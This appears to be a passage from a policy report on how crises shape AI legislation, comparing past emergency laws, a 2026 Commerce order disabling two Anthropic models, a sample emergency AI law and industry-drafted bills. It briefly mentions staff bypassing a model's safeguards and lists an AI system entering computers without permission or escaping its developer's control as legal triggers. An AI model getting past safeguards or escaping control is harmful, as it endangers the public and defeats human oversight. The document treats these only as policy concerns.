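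### How good are laws made in a crisis?

Chatham House observes that crises often produce governance, but not reliably good governance. Two British laws suggest why. Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in July 1991, about ten weeks after a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl. It had responded about as quickly to the Armagh crash, but the dog law worked much less well. The law banned certain types of dog, and owners and police then argued in court about whether particular animals were pit bulls. Courts also had to order banned dogs destroyed in many cases, until Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997.

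Inspectors had spent years preparing the contents of the railway law. Both laws were rushed, so the difference in preparation probably matters more than the speed.

Legislating without a crisis does not guarantee a good law either. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of a new technology by regulating digital home taping. Personal computers soon made most of the act obsolete.

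The US government has already improvised one emergency measure on AI. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) describes a letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive that his staff had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Ball complained that the government gave about 90 minutes' notice.

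The danger may have been real, but the government used an export law to deal with a model's safeguards, and the order affected far more people than it named. Officials with a suitable law might have been able to restrict only the dangerous use.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises make government permanently larger. Government takes on new powers during a war or depression and gives up only some of them afterwards, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet. Agencies and businesses that benefit from the new arrangements defend them, courts treat them as precedents, and the public gets used to them.

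Two American laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are useful to compare because Congress gave only one of them expiry dates. The Authorization for Use of Military Force, signed a week after the attacks, had none. It let the president use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Presidents of both parties relied on it for operations in several countries, including some against Islamic State, and it was still in force more than 20 years later.

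The Patriot Act, signed that October, expanded surveillance. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records. The government secretly used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, as the public learned in 2013. When Section 215 came up for renewal in 2015, Congress banned this bulk collection. The provision lapsed in March 2020, after more than 18 years.

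Both laws largely support Higgs, but they also show that an expiry date can help. Congress kept renewing Section 215 until the public knew how the government was using it, and then the expiry date forced Congress to reconsider it. An expiry date is therefore much more useful if the law also requires officials to disclose what they have done. The comparison is imperfect because the two laws covered different subjects.

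The ratchet does not always operate, since NASA's budget rose and then fell. It can also be useful. British railways kept their automatic brakes after the public had stopped thinking about Armagh, as the law was meant to ensure.

### Too much restriction or too much AI?

People who hope to benefit from AI often fear that a disaster would lead to excessive rules. An article in Just Security compares AI with nuclear power, which had majority support in the United States in the early 1970s. By 1984, after the accident at Three Mile Island, nearly two thirds of Americans opposed expanding it. The article cites an analysis that linked the accident to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Winter and Bullock say that regulation has made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that the resulting air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

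The accident was one cause of this decline, but American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Still, the comparison gives supporters of AI a reason to want precautions before a disaster. Just Security draws this conclusion and recommends government testing and a central system for reporting incidents.

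Others fear that a disaster would mainly lead to more spending on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that national security fears would make the government stop private work on transformative AI and put trillions of dollars into its own project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. This would restrict companies but speed up the technology, much as Sputnik sped up the development of rockets.

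The response to Mythos was a mild example. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Microsoft and other companies joined a project to fix the software flaws the model had found. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can counter the harmful use of open-weight models. A large cyberattack would therefore probably increase spending on defensive AI, whatever new rules it also led to. The pressure to accelerate AI development would probably be stronger if a foreign government were responsible than if an American company had lost control of its own agents.

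### Keeping ideas and agreements ready

In 2023 Ezra Klein predicted that AI regulation would come after something went wrong, such as a death or the failure of critical infrastructure. He advised people with proposals to publish them in detail beforehand, let critics attack them and get to know the officials who might use them. A report with seven readers could matter if five of them were congressional staff.

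Congress had plenty of AI proposals by 2026. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) mentions a bipartisan House report from 2024 and the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, but says leaders of both parties showed little interest in such efforts. A ready proposal still needs a powerful backer. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests starting with measures that already have support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, and attaching them to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. This could make a veto politically harder for the president.

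Chatham House recommends dormant agreements between countries, which diplomats would draft in advance and governments could adopt when politics allowed. It says the main obligations should be fixed early, but governments should be able to choose the parts that suit a particular crisis. Existing institutions should be ready to monitor and enforce the agreements. Organisations such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could also prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty.

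Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many products. A draft existed years before governments agreed to it. This is good evidence that an old draft can save time, but no sudden crisis led to the amendment. A dormant agreement may be just as useful after an election or a change in relations between two countries as after a crisis.

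### A sample prepared law

Chatham House also wants governments to have emergency powers that take effect when specified events occur and are limited by courts and transparency rules. Some of the American bills contain similar ideas. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The hypothetical law below shows the choices a legislature would face.

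| Part | What the law would provide | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system enters outside computers without permission, someone steals a powerful model's weights, or an AI system's actions or advice help to kill or seriously injure at least ten people. More harm must also be likely within 30 days. | Officials could claim that almost any incident was likely to recur |
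| Decision | The commerce secretary decides after receiving written findings from CAISI, and a federal court reviews the decision within seven days | The president could put pressure on CAISI's staff or replace them |
| Powers | The secretary can demand records and suspend the model or activity involved, but cannot seize a model or change its political answers | Officials could threaten a suspension to win unrelated concessions |
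| Expiry of an order | 14 days, or up to 90 if the court agrees, after which only Congress can extend it | Officials could issue a new order based on nearly the same facts |
| Expiry of the law | Three years, with a public report on every use | Congress could renew it without reading the reports |

The trigger is the hardest part to write. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European duty to report serious incidents depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear. This uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The sample law should therefore let CAISI investigate on its own initiative, so a company cannot prevent a response by deciding its accident does not count.

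The Hugging Face breach would have met the first condition if the law covered tests of unreleased models. If the secretary had suspended those tests on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced its role, the court would have had to review the order by 28 July. The order would have ended on 4 August, or on 19 October with the longest extension. But the House planned to be away from mid-September until after the November election, so the suspension would probably have lapsed without a vote. If the law instead kept the order in force until Congress acted, the president could prolong it by persuading a few allies to delay a vote.

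The computer failures of November 2026 show the danger of a broader trigger. AI tools had found software flaws, and hurried repairs had probably caused some of the failures. If the law had covered any disruption of essential services to which AI contributed, officials could have suspended those tools, which would have left the remaining flaws for hackers to find.

The sample law would not have allowed the June order against Anthropic unless bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had led to one of the listed events. Someone worried about catastrophe might call this a serious defect and add near misses to the trigger. Someone worried about abuse would reply that testers can eventually get past almost any model's safeguards, so the change would let officials suspend whichever company they liked.

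The second worry has some basis. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* discusses a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department considered these terms too onerous. It could have stopped at ending the contract, but it also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries. Winter and Bullock consider this an apparent abuse, but point out that government might need to take similar steps quickly in a real emergency. Independent findings and a fast court review would make it harder to use the sample law as a punishment, though a compliant agency and a deferential judge could defeat both safeguards.

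### Who benefits when companies write the proposal?

According to Curi, AI executives saw no chance of regulation passing in October 2026 but were already educating members of Congress in the hope of shaping later laws. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes their aim as briefing Congress before angry legislators start writing laws.

Anthropic went further and circulated a bill. According to Politico, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant calls the bill remarkably self-serving. Wilkins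 (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, objects that the bill would give AI companies significant discretion.

These thresholds closely match existing ones in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophes that companies have to plan for. Anthropic's bill would instead use them to limit when government may intervene, so they would protect companies more than constrain them. The Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, might not have met the thresholds.

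Industry proposals can still be useful, because companies often know the technology best. Railroad companies had agreed on a standard coupler before Congress set a deadline for fitting automatic ones. An AI company might draft sensible technical standards but leave out penalties, rules for internal tests or the right of states to set stricter rules. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival.

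The timing of a proposal affects how much scrutiny it gets. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI was clearly trying to influence Congress, but publishing the plan let Khan and other outsiders go through it provision by provision. If a company kept its draft private until after a disaster, legislators might have only a few days to find the loopholes. Congressional staff and independent groups could find them more easily if they had already written a competing draft.
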